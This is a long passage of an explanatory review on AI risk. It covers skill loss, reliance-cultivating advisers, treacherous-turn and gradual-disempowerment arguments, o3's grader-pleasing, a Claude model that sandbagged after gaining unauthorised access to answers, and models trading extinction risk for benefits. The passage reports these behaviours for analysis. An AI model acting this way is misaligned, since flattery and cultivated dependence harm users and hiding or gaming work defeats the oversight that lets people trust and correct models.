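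*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm whose AI keeps improving. In the main simulation, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it begins to run short of senior staff because juniors have had too little practice on difficult work. The loss reaches 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. The firm's capacity for work that the AI does not cover falls much further, by 41% to 79% over the same period. These figures depend on assumptions about how fast AI will improve and spread, so they are scenarios rather than forecasts. They suggest that when a firm's AI keeps improving, output may be one of the last measures to show a problem.

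### When an adviser gains from being relied on

In these workplace models, skill fades simply because people stop practising. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, considers whether an AI system that maximises users' approval might gain more of it by making them more reliant on the system. The system in this model can only give advice, which people can ignore. But how often they ignore it may change over time, so this limit may be less safe than it sounds.

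Oberman uses *ε* for reliance, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. A person with *ε* = 0 ignores the adviser entirely, and one with *ε* = 1 always complies. After each message, reliance changes as follows:

next *ε* = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*)

Here *η* is how strongly the message builds reliance, 1 − *ε* is how much further reliance can grow, and *δ* is the rate at which reliance fades. For example, *ε* rises as a driver gradually stops questioning satellite navigation.

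In each round the adviser sends either a plain answer, which is as useful as possible and builds no reliance, or a cultivating message, which is more flattering or engaging but slightly less useful. Because it is less useful, the cultivating message earns a little less approval, by an amount Oberman calls *c*. The user's approval also includes a bonus of *α* times *ε*, because people who already defer to an adviser question its answers less and rate them more highly. A cultivating message therefore loses some approval now but gains a little in every later round.

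Whether the investment pays depends on how many rounds remain. In Oberman's example, a cultivating message costs 0.1 units of approval and raises reliance from 0 to 0.01. With *α* set to 1, this adds 0.01 units of approval to each later round. The adviser values each round at 95% of the one before, and reliance does not fade during a session but returns to zero at the end. Over *n* later rounds, a cultivating message in the first round brings back

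0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

In a fifteen-round session, cultivating gains 0.097 over the fourteen rounds after the first. This is slightly less than it loses, so the best policy is to give plain answers throughout. With sixteen rounds, the gain rises to 0.102, which is more than the loss, so cultivating is better.

At sixteen rounds, the adviser cultivates only once, in the first round, because too few rounds remain by the second, and reliance rises by just one percentage point. If the relationship went on indefinitely with no reset, the same adviser would cultivate for 64 rounds, until its advice governed about 47% of the person's behaviour. In the example, a person left alone always does a hard task that they value, while the adviser steers them towards an easier one. About 47% of the time, then, the person would fail to do the task they valued.

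The fifteen-round figure comes from illustrative numbers, so it is not a safe limit for real conversations. If each cultivating message raised reliance by ten percentage points instead of one, three rounds would be enough to make cultivating reliance worthwhile. Oberman also assumes, without measuring it, that reliance raises approval. More generally, the same system, trained on the same reward, may behave differently depending on the expected length of its interaction with a user. A safety test that uses only short conversations could miss this, and an assistant that remembers earlier sessions is in effect having one long conversation. Wiping its memory often enough removes the incentive to cultivate reliance, but users lose the benefits of continuity and do not regain any skills they have lost.

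This model and alignment myopia appear to conflict. Denton and colleagues blame training that optimises only for the present, whereas Oberman's adviser cultivates reliance because it looks ahead, and a sufficiently impatient adviser would give only plain answers. But approval is a poor target in both accounts. With the GPT-4o update, agreeable answers seem to have won approval immediately. In Oberman's terms, that would make the cost of cultivating reliance negative, so flattery would benefit the adviser in a session of any length. Training an assistant to maximise approval over a year instead of a minute would not solve this problem and could make it worse.

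### The comparison with social media

According to Denton and colleagues, social media platforms that had found clicks and likes to be poor guides turned to longer-term measures, but these mostly tracked retention and continued engagement, on which a habit-forming product also scores well. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to "long-term user satisfaction". This could help or repeat the platforms' mistake, depending on how the company measures satisfaction.

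Li and colleagues compare how feeds and assistants respond to people. A feed records what someone clicks on and how long they look, uses this to estimate their interests and choose the next posts, and then records their reaction to those. An assistant's next answer similarly depends on what the user has asked, corrected and confided. In both cases, a sequence can do harm even if every item in it is acceptable. A moderator could approve every post in a feed that showed a teenager little except other people's successes. Likewise, one sympathetic reply about a quarrel may be fine, but fifty could convince someone that the other person was never worth trusting.

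The feedback may be tighter with an assistant than with a social media feed, because an assistant writes new text to suit the user, whereas a feed mostly selects from existing posts. People also tell an assistant directly what they fear and want, it may remember this between sessions, and they may consult the same one about work, money and love. Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and have not shown that assistants influence people more than feeds do. They use social media as a guide to what researchers should measure, and do not claim that the harms will be of the same kind or size.

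Comparing AI assistants with social media cannot settle much about assistants, because the harms of social media are still in dispute. One study that Li and colleagues cite found that the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others and small or absent for the rest. People also use the two technologies differently. Most of the ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues sampled were practical requests, which usually have a natural end, unlike a social media feed. The comparison fits better for AI companions and for people who talk to a general assistant about their feelings every night.

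### Why not treat it like mental arithmetic?

The main reply to this argument is that people have given up skills before and were right to do so. Few adults can do long division in their heads, and most don't seem to miss it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. Plato worried that writing would weaken memory, but hardly anyone now thinks literacy has made people less intelligent. The paper leaves open whether generative AI will follow the same pattern.

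The reply works best for skills that don't lead to anything else. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who faces routine tasks, tasks that build skill, and novel tasks that only a skilled person can do well. An unskilled worker who does a routine or skill-building task by hand gives up 5 points of immediate reward. Doing a routine task, such as simple arithmetic, gives the worker a 5% chance of becoming skilled, while doing a skill-building task, such as a calculus proof, gives a 30% chance. Under the paper's illustrative settings, the worker does best to delegate the arithmetic and write the proof. Much of the value of practice comes from the novel tasks, which are worth 100 points when a skilled human does them and 1 when the worker delegates them to AI. If AI can do those tasks too, as it increasingly can, there is less reason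 to practise.

The harm from lacking a skill also depends on how reliable the tool is. A calculator's answer rarely needs checking, so someone who cannot do the sum loses little, but a junior lawyer who never learned to read a contract closely may not notice that an assistant has overlooked a clause. The comparison with calculators becomes stronger as assistants make fewer mistakes, although people who rarely see mistakes may also stop looking for them.

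Who controls the tool also matters. A user owns a calculator, which costs little and works the same way for years, but an assistant is a service. The company that runs it can raise the price, withdraw a model or change its behaviour over a weekend, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. In the toy example, the worker with the improving assistant was safe only while the assistant remained available.

Finally, the reply applies only to abilities that a tool can replace. A calculator can do sums for someone who has forgotten how, but if months with an agreeable AI companion leave a person unable to tolerate disagreement, no tool can get along with other people on their behalf.

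## The case that today's usefulness says little about catastrophe

Even if the worries about repeated use all proved wrong, and people who had used assistants for ten years kept their skills and their friends, most of those mainly concerned about catastrophe would hardly change their estimate of the danger. Some expect later systems to behave differently once they are strong enough to resist correction. Others think people could lose their influence over society through a long series of sensible handovers to AI. Another worry is that revenue from popular assistants helps fund riskier successors. These arguments don't depend on one another, so a reader might accept one and reject the rest.

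### Good behaviour from a system with no better option

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical period in which AI takes over driving and guides military robots. Accidents happen, but smarter systems cause fewer of them, so people reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then build a far more capable system, test it in isolation, find it cooperative and release it, with disastrous results.

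Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for an AI that cooperates while it is weak, then pursues its own aims once nobody can stop it. A system whose goals conflict with its developers' goals will probably fail if it pursues its own while the developers can still retrain it or shut it down. Its best strategy is to behave well for now, which is also what a system with good goals would do. Tests of behaviour may therefore fail to tell the two apart, and a more capable system would be better at passing them.

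In some versions of the turn, the AI is not pretending at the start. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving useful answers and earning money. Later it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the same goal more effectively, though the sponsor would never have wanted this.

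Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the problem in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement *A Closer Look at Before and After* separates the time before AI could kill everyone from the time after. Developers can run tests only in the earlier period, but the results have to hold in the later one. The supplement compares this to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be a safe dictator of the country. Bob has no army and the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good conduct reveals little about what he would do with real power. Researchers could try to trick an AI into believing it had a chance to seize control, but that would test only systems weak enough to fall for the trick.

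### Four years without a catastrophe

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so by December 2026 the public had used it for four years without a catastrophe. To see how reassuring this should be, assume that each year carries the same probability of catastrophe, *p*. The chance of getting through four years is then (1 − *p*)⁴. The 95% confidence limit is the value of *p* at which four clean years would have had only a 5% chance:

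(1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

The record therefore rules out only annual risks above about 53%, and few people thought the risk was that high. If the true risk were 10% a year, the world would still have had a 66% chance of reaching this point without a catastrophe. Ruling out a constant risk of 1% a year would take about 300 years without one.

Billions of harmless messages show that the average risk per message is tiny, but people will also send billions of messages next year. If next year's traffic equals a quarter of all messages so far, the limit on next year's risk is 53%, the same as the limit from counting four harmless years. If use has grown so fast that next year's traffic equals half of all messages so far, the limit rises to 78%.

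The record also does little to settle more moderate disagreements. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% a year would have put the chance of four years without a catastrophe at 92%, and someone who thinks it is 0.1% would have put it at 99.6%. A person who initially considered the two estimates equally likely should now give the higher one a 48% chance of being right.

People who expect a treacherous turn would go further and reject the assumption that the risk is constant. They think the risk was close to zero while AI systems were too weak to take over, and will jump once they are strong enough. If they are right, one would expect four years without a catastrophe however large the later danger is.

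Critics can fairly object that this view is hard to refute, because a clean record so far is consistent with both a later catastrophe and a safe future. The risk could also fall over time if safety methods improved faster than the systems became dangerous. Anyone who dismisses the record needs other evidence, and the most relevant comes from experiments on why models behave well.

### Whether good conduct carries over

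*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether reinforcement learning teaches models to seek high scores from the grader, the automated process that scores their answers, instead of doing what developers intend. A model's ordinary good behaviour doesn't show which motive it has, because graders usually reward what developers want, and both motives then lead to the same answer.

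To separate the motives, the researchers gave two copies of a model different beliefs by training each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

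The team repeated this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have shown the opposite pattern. Across 14 coding evaluations, o3 also sided more with the grader over users and developers as training went on, although the trend was stronger in some evaluations than others.

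These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the result does not describe the model the public used. Seeking graders' approval is also very different from planning to seize power. Such a model has a reason to behave well whenever a competent grader is checking its work. The danger arises when there is no grader, or when the model can fool the grader. Penalising bad behaviour may only teach the model more about what graders dislike.

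Some models have already hidden things from people who might check their work. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is a small-scale version of the concealment Bostrom described, although the model revealed it in its written reasoning. Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested, which makes good results harder to interpret.

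Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

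Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, is less optimistic about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey writes that such training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the narrowest training carried over worst. Their better results suggest that developers can reduce the problem.

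None of the models in these experiments could have taken over. The results still matter because if good conduct in one ordinary situation often fails to carry over to another, developers have little reason to expect it to persist after a much larger change.

### Gaps in the argument for a takeover

For a treacherous turn to happen, an AI system must have long-term goals that conflict badly with human goals, and enough power to impose its own. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) questions whether AI systems will meet each of these requirements.

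An AI could be good at making Walmart profitable without seizing every opportunity to increase Walmart's profits. Many employers prefer staff who reliably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means, and they may want the same from AI. In 2022, Grace described a possible future in which most of the demand for AI was for tools that transform text and images. Developers have since built systems that work through long tasks by themselves, so there is clearly demand for some goal-directed behaviour, but it remains unclear whether that demand extends to the relentless kind that Bostrom feared.

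Grace also doubts that a small error in an AI's values would be disastrous. Image generators learn from examples what a face looks like and rarely leave out the nose, so a system that learned human values from examples might be similarly accurate. But nobody knows how small the error would have to be to avoid disaster. Grace accepts that the comparison fails if training produces a system that only pretends to share human values.

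A short time horizon would remove much of the motive for a treacherous turn, because a model that cares only about its score on the present task gains nothing by waiting years to betray its developers. The models that Højmark and colleagues studied might be like this, since the researchers' method cannot distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else.

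Finally, greater intelligence may not bring overwhelming power. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and Grace argues that a single system somewhat smarter than a person could not match that. This is a good reply to stories about one machine outwitting humanity overnight, but a weaker one to scenarios in which many AI systems work together, a possibility Grace leaves open.

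Language models give some further grounds for hope. They learn largely by imitating human writing, and their aims in conversation seem broadly human, as AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) points out. But newer reasoning models are also trained with rewards for correct answers to hard problems, however they reach them. The essay compares this to the training of AlphaZero, which is known for its alien-looking strategies in board games, and warns that such training could pull models away from human-like aims. The growing tendency of o3 to please graders during its training fits that concern.

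These objections are good reasons to lower one's estimate of the chance of a takeover. But they concern how training works and what kinds of systems people will build, so they do not make four years of satisfied users much better evidence that a takeover is unlikely.

### Losing influence one sensible step at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power even if no AI has hostile goals. The paper notes that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people's labour, ideas and cooperation, and partly because people can vote or take their business elsewhere. If AI can supply the labour, ideas and cooperation more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to make them.

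A company that replaces staff with cheaper AI can undercut its rivals, who then have to do the same or lose business. Each owner may be acting sensibly, but as wages make up less of total income, workers' spending has less influence over what companies produce. Total output could keep growing, so ordinary measures of prosperity would not show this loss of influence.

Culture could change in a similar way. Until recently, people produced nearly all news, stories and political arguments, and an idea spread only if other people chose to pass it on. As AI systems write more of this material and keep more people company, ideas could spread widely even if they harm the people who absorb them.

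The political route to catastrophe depends on how much governments need their citizens. A state that relies on people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army has to keep many of them content. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, compares a government funded by AI companies to one that is funded by oil and so has little incentive to look after its people. The paper overstates the comparison by claiming that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those two countries better illustrate how a government can provide a comfortable life while giving citizens little say.

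These changes could reinforce one another. Voters might ask the state to protect jobs, but companies that grew rich by replacing workers could spend some of their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

A town council, for example, might let AI summarise residents' complaints, then rank them, then draft the budget. Councillors could overrule it at any time, but after ten years they might employ nobody able to write an alternative. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes this cycle, in which each decision that bypasses human judgement leaves people less able to contest the next. In the end, people keep their votes and formal authority but have little actual power.

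Delegation does not have to end in a permanent loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them, and argues that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A patient who lets the surgeon choose the technique still decides whether to have the operation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that handing over authority is an existential catastrophe only if people permanently lose their influence and any realistic means of recovering it. A council that could rehire its budget staff has not reached that point. Each step from delegation to permanent loss needs its own evidence, and most of that evidence does not yet exist.

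Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, has a different complaint, that these scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and almost none that would slow the process. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which would be historically unusual. People who see a threat to their livelihoods tend to organise, and their reaction depends on how they interpret the change as well as on its actual effects. Just as a panic can ruin a sound bank, widespread fear of AI could change the course of AI before the feared losses arrived.

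This is the most serious objection to the gradual argument. Defenders of the argument can reply that resistance depends on leverage, such as the threat of a strike or a lost election, and that people would be losing this leverage. Opposition might succeed if it formed while employers still needed workers, but fail if it formed twenty years later. Growing prosperity could delay that opposition, because people rarely organise against something that seems to be making them better off. Jedlička also does not expect resistance to make the transition calm, since the conflict over AI could itself be among the worst disruptions.

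### Signs of lost judgement in real conversations

*Gradual Disempowerment* shares two authors with *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how individual users may lose influence over their own lives. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values.

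Their example is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince the resident that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure a resident who cares about the forest into putting economic needs first. Or it might misstate the resident's view in a draft public comment, which the resident then submits for lack of time.

A Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of risk. Since a transcript rarely reveals a user's real values, the ratings mostly measure the potential for harm. For example, an assistant confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counts as "severe" potential for false beliefs.

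| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or actions | each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had actually acted against their values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
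| The same, in conversations about software development | under 1% |

In some of the worst conversations, Claude told users their theories of persecution were confirmed. In others, it wrote romantic messages that people sent and immediately regretted. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at Claude's rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

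With events this rare, small errors by the rating model could greatly distort the estimate. If the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. Its ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The study could also miss harm, because it examined each conversation separately and users who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

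The researchers then examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, which suggests that these users hadn't noticed. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values, but the researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret.

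The share of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

User approval does not seem to lead directly to training that favours disempowering answers. The researchers used 360 prompts written to invite such answers to test a model of the kind developers use to score answers during training. Picking the answers it scored highest did not much change the share that were disempowering. Training with this model's scores would probably not make the problem much worse, but it would not correct it either.

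The study gives the gradual argument some support, because it found people approving of exchanges that may weaken their judgement. But it did not examine institutions, and people's judgement is only loosely linked to their influence over institutions. Independent-minded people could still lose their bargaining power if employers and the state stopped needing them, and someone who asks Claude to script a difficult message may keep just as much say over how the country is run.

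### Paying for the next system

Even if an assistant never misled anyone, the income from it could increase the danger by speeding up work on more capable models. Free users help fund that work too, because a large audience attracts advertisers and investors. Rivals then have to move faster to keep up. Bostrom expected that by the time dangerous systems were close, large industries would have a stake in continuing, and too much money would have gone into AI for anyone to stop. Faster development also leaves less time for safety research before the systems become dangerous, which hurts that research if it needs time more than money.

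An invented calculation shows why someone might care about each subscriber's tiny contribution to the risk. Suppose the spending of 100 million subscribers raises the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With about 8 billion people alive, that amounts to 8 million expected deaths, or one for every 12 or 13 subscribers, which is more harm than the time they save on emails could plausibly offset.

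But the result depends entirely on the assumed tenth of a point, which nobody has measured. If investors would have supplied the money anyway, the subscribers' effect would be much smaller. It could even be favourable if their money went to a careful developer that would otherwise have lost ground to a reckless one, or paid for safety research that worked. The argument does show that a user's satisfaction cannot reveal the size of this effect, or even whether it is good or bad. It leaves open how much catastrophic risk would be worth accepting for AI's benefits.

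Wide use also has the benefit of exposing faults while they are still small. Millions of people will try things that no tester thought of. OpenAI, for example, noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days of releasing the update. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argues that because models improve in steps, developers can improve their safeguards in steps too. His argument resembles the "normal technology" view that societies can correct harms as they appear, but applied to the models themselves.

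Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that this works only for faults that appear while people can still fix them. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that their argument assumes a sharp line between weak AI and superintelligent AI. If capabilities grow gradually, developers can check each generation with the help of the previous one, and they only ever have to predict a small change.

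Gradual growth would make a perfectly timed betrayal less likely, because a system that misjudged its own strength might try to take over while people could still stop it. It would not remove the problem entirely, since at some point a system would have a realistic chance of taking over for the first time. Current models seem poor at hiding dangerous tendencies. In evaluations that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal grader-pleasing, two versions of o3 openly reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. As long as models remain this easy to catch, wide use and close study should reveal some dangerous tendencies early. They would reveal fewer if later models learned to hide such reasoning.

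## The case for accepting some catastrophic risk in exchange for benefits

Someone can believe that advanced AI might kill everyone and still want people to build it, much as an ill patient may agree to a dangerous operation. People who take this view mostly hope for benefits that later systems could bring, such as much faster economic growth or cures for the diseases of old age. To decide how much risk those benefits would justify, they need to measure wealth, longer lives and extinction on one scale. A few economists and philosophers have built models that try to do this.

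### Trading survival for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines a society choosing how many years, *T*, to run a powerful AI. Each year raises everyone's consumption of goods and services at a rate *g* and carries a probability *d* of human extinction, so the chance of surviving all *T* years is e^(−*dT*). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger come at the start and that any survivors enjoy the higher consumption from then on.

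The model also requires a value for being alive, *v*, which is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to a typical American, who consumes $40,000 a year, so *v* is roughly 6.

In one version of the model, each 1% increase in consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people already are. Economists call this log utility. Wellbeing after *T* years is then *v* + *gT*, and society should choose *T* to maximise

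expected wellbeing = e^(−*dT*) × (*v* + *gT*)

Running the AI for one more year adds *g* to wellbeing but risks losing everything, at an expected cost of *d* × (*v* + *gT*). It is worth continuing until the two are equal:

*g* = *d*(*v* + *gT*), so *T* = 1/*d* − *v*/*g*

With growth of 10% a year, an extinction risk of 1% a year and *v* = 6, this gives 100 − 60 = 40 years. Over that time, consumption would rise 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. Expected wellbeing would rise only about 12%, from 6 to 6.7, because there is a one-in-three chance that nobody survives to enjoy the wealth.

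If the risk is 2% a year instead, the formula gives a negative number of years, so society should never turn the AI on. The threshold is *d* = *g*/*v*, or about 1.7% a year. Jones describes the 1% and 2% figures as "completely made up", and nobody can measure the real risk precisely enough to know whether it is above or below 1.7%.

### When extra wealth matters less

Log utility has no ceiling, so enough wealth can compensate for almost any danger. Many economists think that extra consumption loses its value faster than this. Jones represents the speed with a number, γ, which equals 1 for log utility. When γ is 2, wellbeing in the model is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. Wellbeing is 6 today and could never exceed 7, even with infinite wealth. The best choices at a risk of 1% a year then look very different:

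| γ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk that society takes when it adopts AI, and assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI. With γ = 2, even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would justify a risk of only about 7%. That wealth would raise wellbeing from 6 to 7, which by itself would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same rise, and this halves the acceptable risk.

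Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than greater wealth does. If AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29%, with γ = 2 and growth of 10%. An extra year of life doesn't lose value the way a third car does, and the model measures it in the same units as the risk of death. The case for a large gamble therefore rests mainly on medicine, and it assumes that people who decline the gamble will never get that medicine by a safer route.

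Jones's model leaves out spending on safety, which might lower the risk, and Jones says it may be best to delay AI until more spending no longer lowers it. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse and would accept less risk than the model allows.

### An operation or Russian roulette

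Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the medical argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom thinks that launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would carry substantial risk, but notes that about 170,000 people die every day without it. Bostrom therefore compares launching it to heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die soon, rather than to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing.

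The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which implies an average of 1,400 more years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

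(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence cured many diseases but did little about ageing, and people gained only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%.

Bostrom does not conclude that people should launch at a risk of 97%, since they could also wait while researchers made the system safer. Waiting costs lives as well. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after it and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the danger, the solution to Bostrom's timing model amounts to launching once the remaining risk has fallen to

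(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If a system initially had a 50% chance of killing everyone and safety work cut that risk by a tenth each year, the best time to launch in the model, with *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, would be after 9.4 years, when the risk had fallen to 19%. If safety work halved the risk each year, the best time would be after 3.9 years, with a remaining risk of about 3%. If safety work made no progress, it would be best to launch at once despite the 50% risk, because waiting would gain nothing.

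Bostrom then adds three complications, one after another. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Each extra year adds less to a life that is already long | 8.4 years | 21% |

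In this example the complications change the wait by only a few years, but discounting has a much larger effect when safety work is slow. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years of life are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice then falls from 97% to 44%. If the starting risk is 50% and safety work removes only a hundredth of the risk each year, discounting changes the advice from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait.

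The timing model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year from the start, which gives people an average of 40 more years. The actual rate is about 0.8% of the world's population a year (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year), because most people are still far from old age. With that rate, the optimal risk at launch under the formula would be about 6% instead of 19%. The best answer for people alive today is probably between the two, since their death rate will rise as they age.

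### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely. Researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing about it, and could use it in their work. In one scenario, safety work reduces the danger at a rate of 5% a year before the system exists, 70% a year for the first few months afterwards and 25% a year for the year after that, and then slows again.

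If the system is five years away and the starting risk is 50%, the best plan in this scenario is to pause for 1.3 years once it exists, which leaves a risk of about 20%. If developers could also build the system sooner, the best plan in the model is to build it as fast as possible and then pause for the same 1.3 years, accepting a risk of about 26% to save the people who would otherwise have died in the meantime. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This approach resembles the hope that developers can use each generation of models to check the next, but it requires them to pause just when the pressure to release is likely to be strongest.

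It is doubtful that anyone could keep to that pause. Bostrom writes that it is unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. If competition forced a launch as soon as the system was ready, the risk in the five-year scenario would be about 39% instead of 20%. Someone who followed the advice to hurry but could not secure the pause would face that higher risk.

Bostrom also lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire. It might come too early, move the work to less careful countries or military projects, or become permanent. Chips could also keep improving during the pause, leading to explosive progress when it ended. For these reasons, Bostrom says the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

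Progress in ordinary medicine would strengthen the case for waiting. If death rates fell to those of healthy 20-year-olds before superintelligence is launched, the best pause in one of Bostrom's scenarios would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Bostrom considers such medical progress more plausible if superintelligence is decades away, but does not estimate how likely it is. This is a serious gap, because his argument relies heavily on the deaths that would occur during a pause. More limited AI systems might speed up research on ageing without being able to take over.

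### Killing 97% so that 3% can live

Bostrom writes in a footnote that the probability of doom can stand more generally for the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. Critics have pointed out that the now-or-never rule would then accept a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, though hardly anyone would think this acceptable. It would pass because the average person would have 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years left, which is more than the 40 they would have without the launch.

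The original gamble is arguably worse than the certain death of 97% of people. The surviving 3% could have children and rebuild, whereas a 97% chance of extinction would probably leave no one to do so. The same objection applies to Bostrom's later models, although the numbers are less extreme. By the same arithmetic, a plan that launches at a 20% risk of extinction is no worse than one that is certain to kill one person in five.

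Bostrom replies that the simple rule only identifies when a launch would increase average life expectancy, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. For example, it doesn't account for how the benefits are distributed. He also suggests that deliberately killing part of the population may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean that life expectancy alone cannot determine whether the risk is acceptable. Anyone who uses the 97% figure to argue for launching quickly also needs to argue that the gamble is fair to the people who would lose by it.

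### Paying for safety

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are much less willing to accept the risk. They imagine a benevolent planner deciding for humanity whether to develop AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people. If the AI's goals matched human interests, the economy could grow roughly as fast as computing power, which has historically grown 20–30% a year. If they did not, humanity might go extinct immediately or later.

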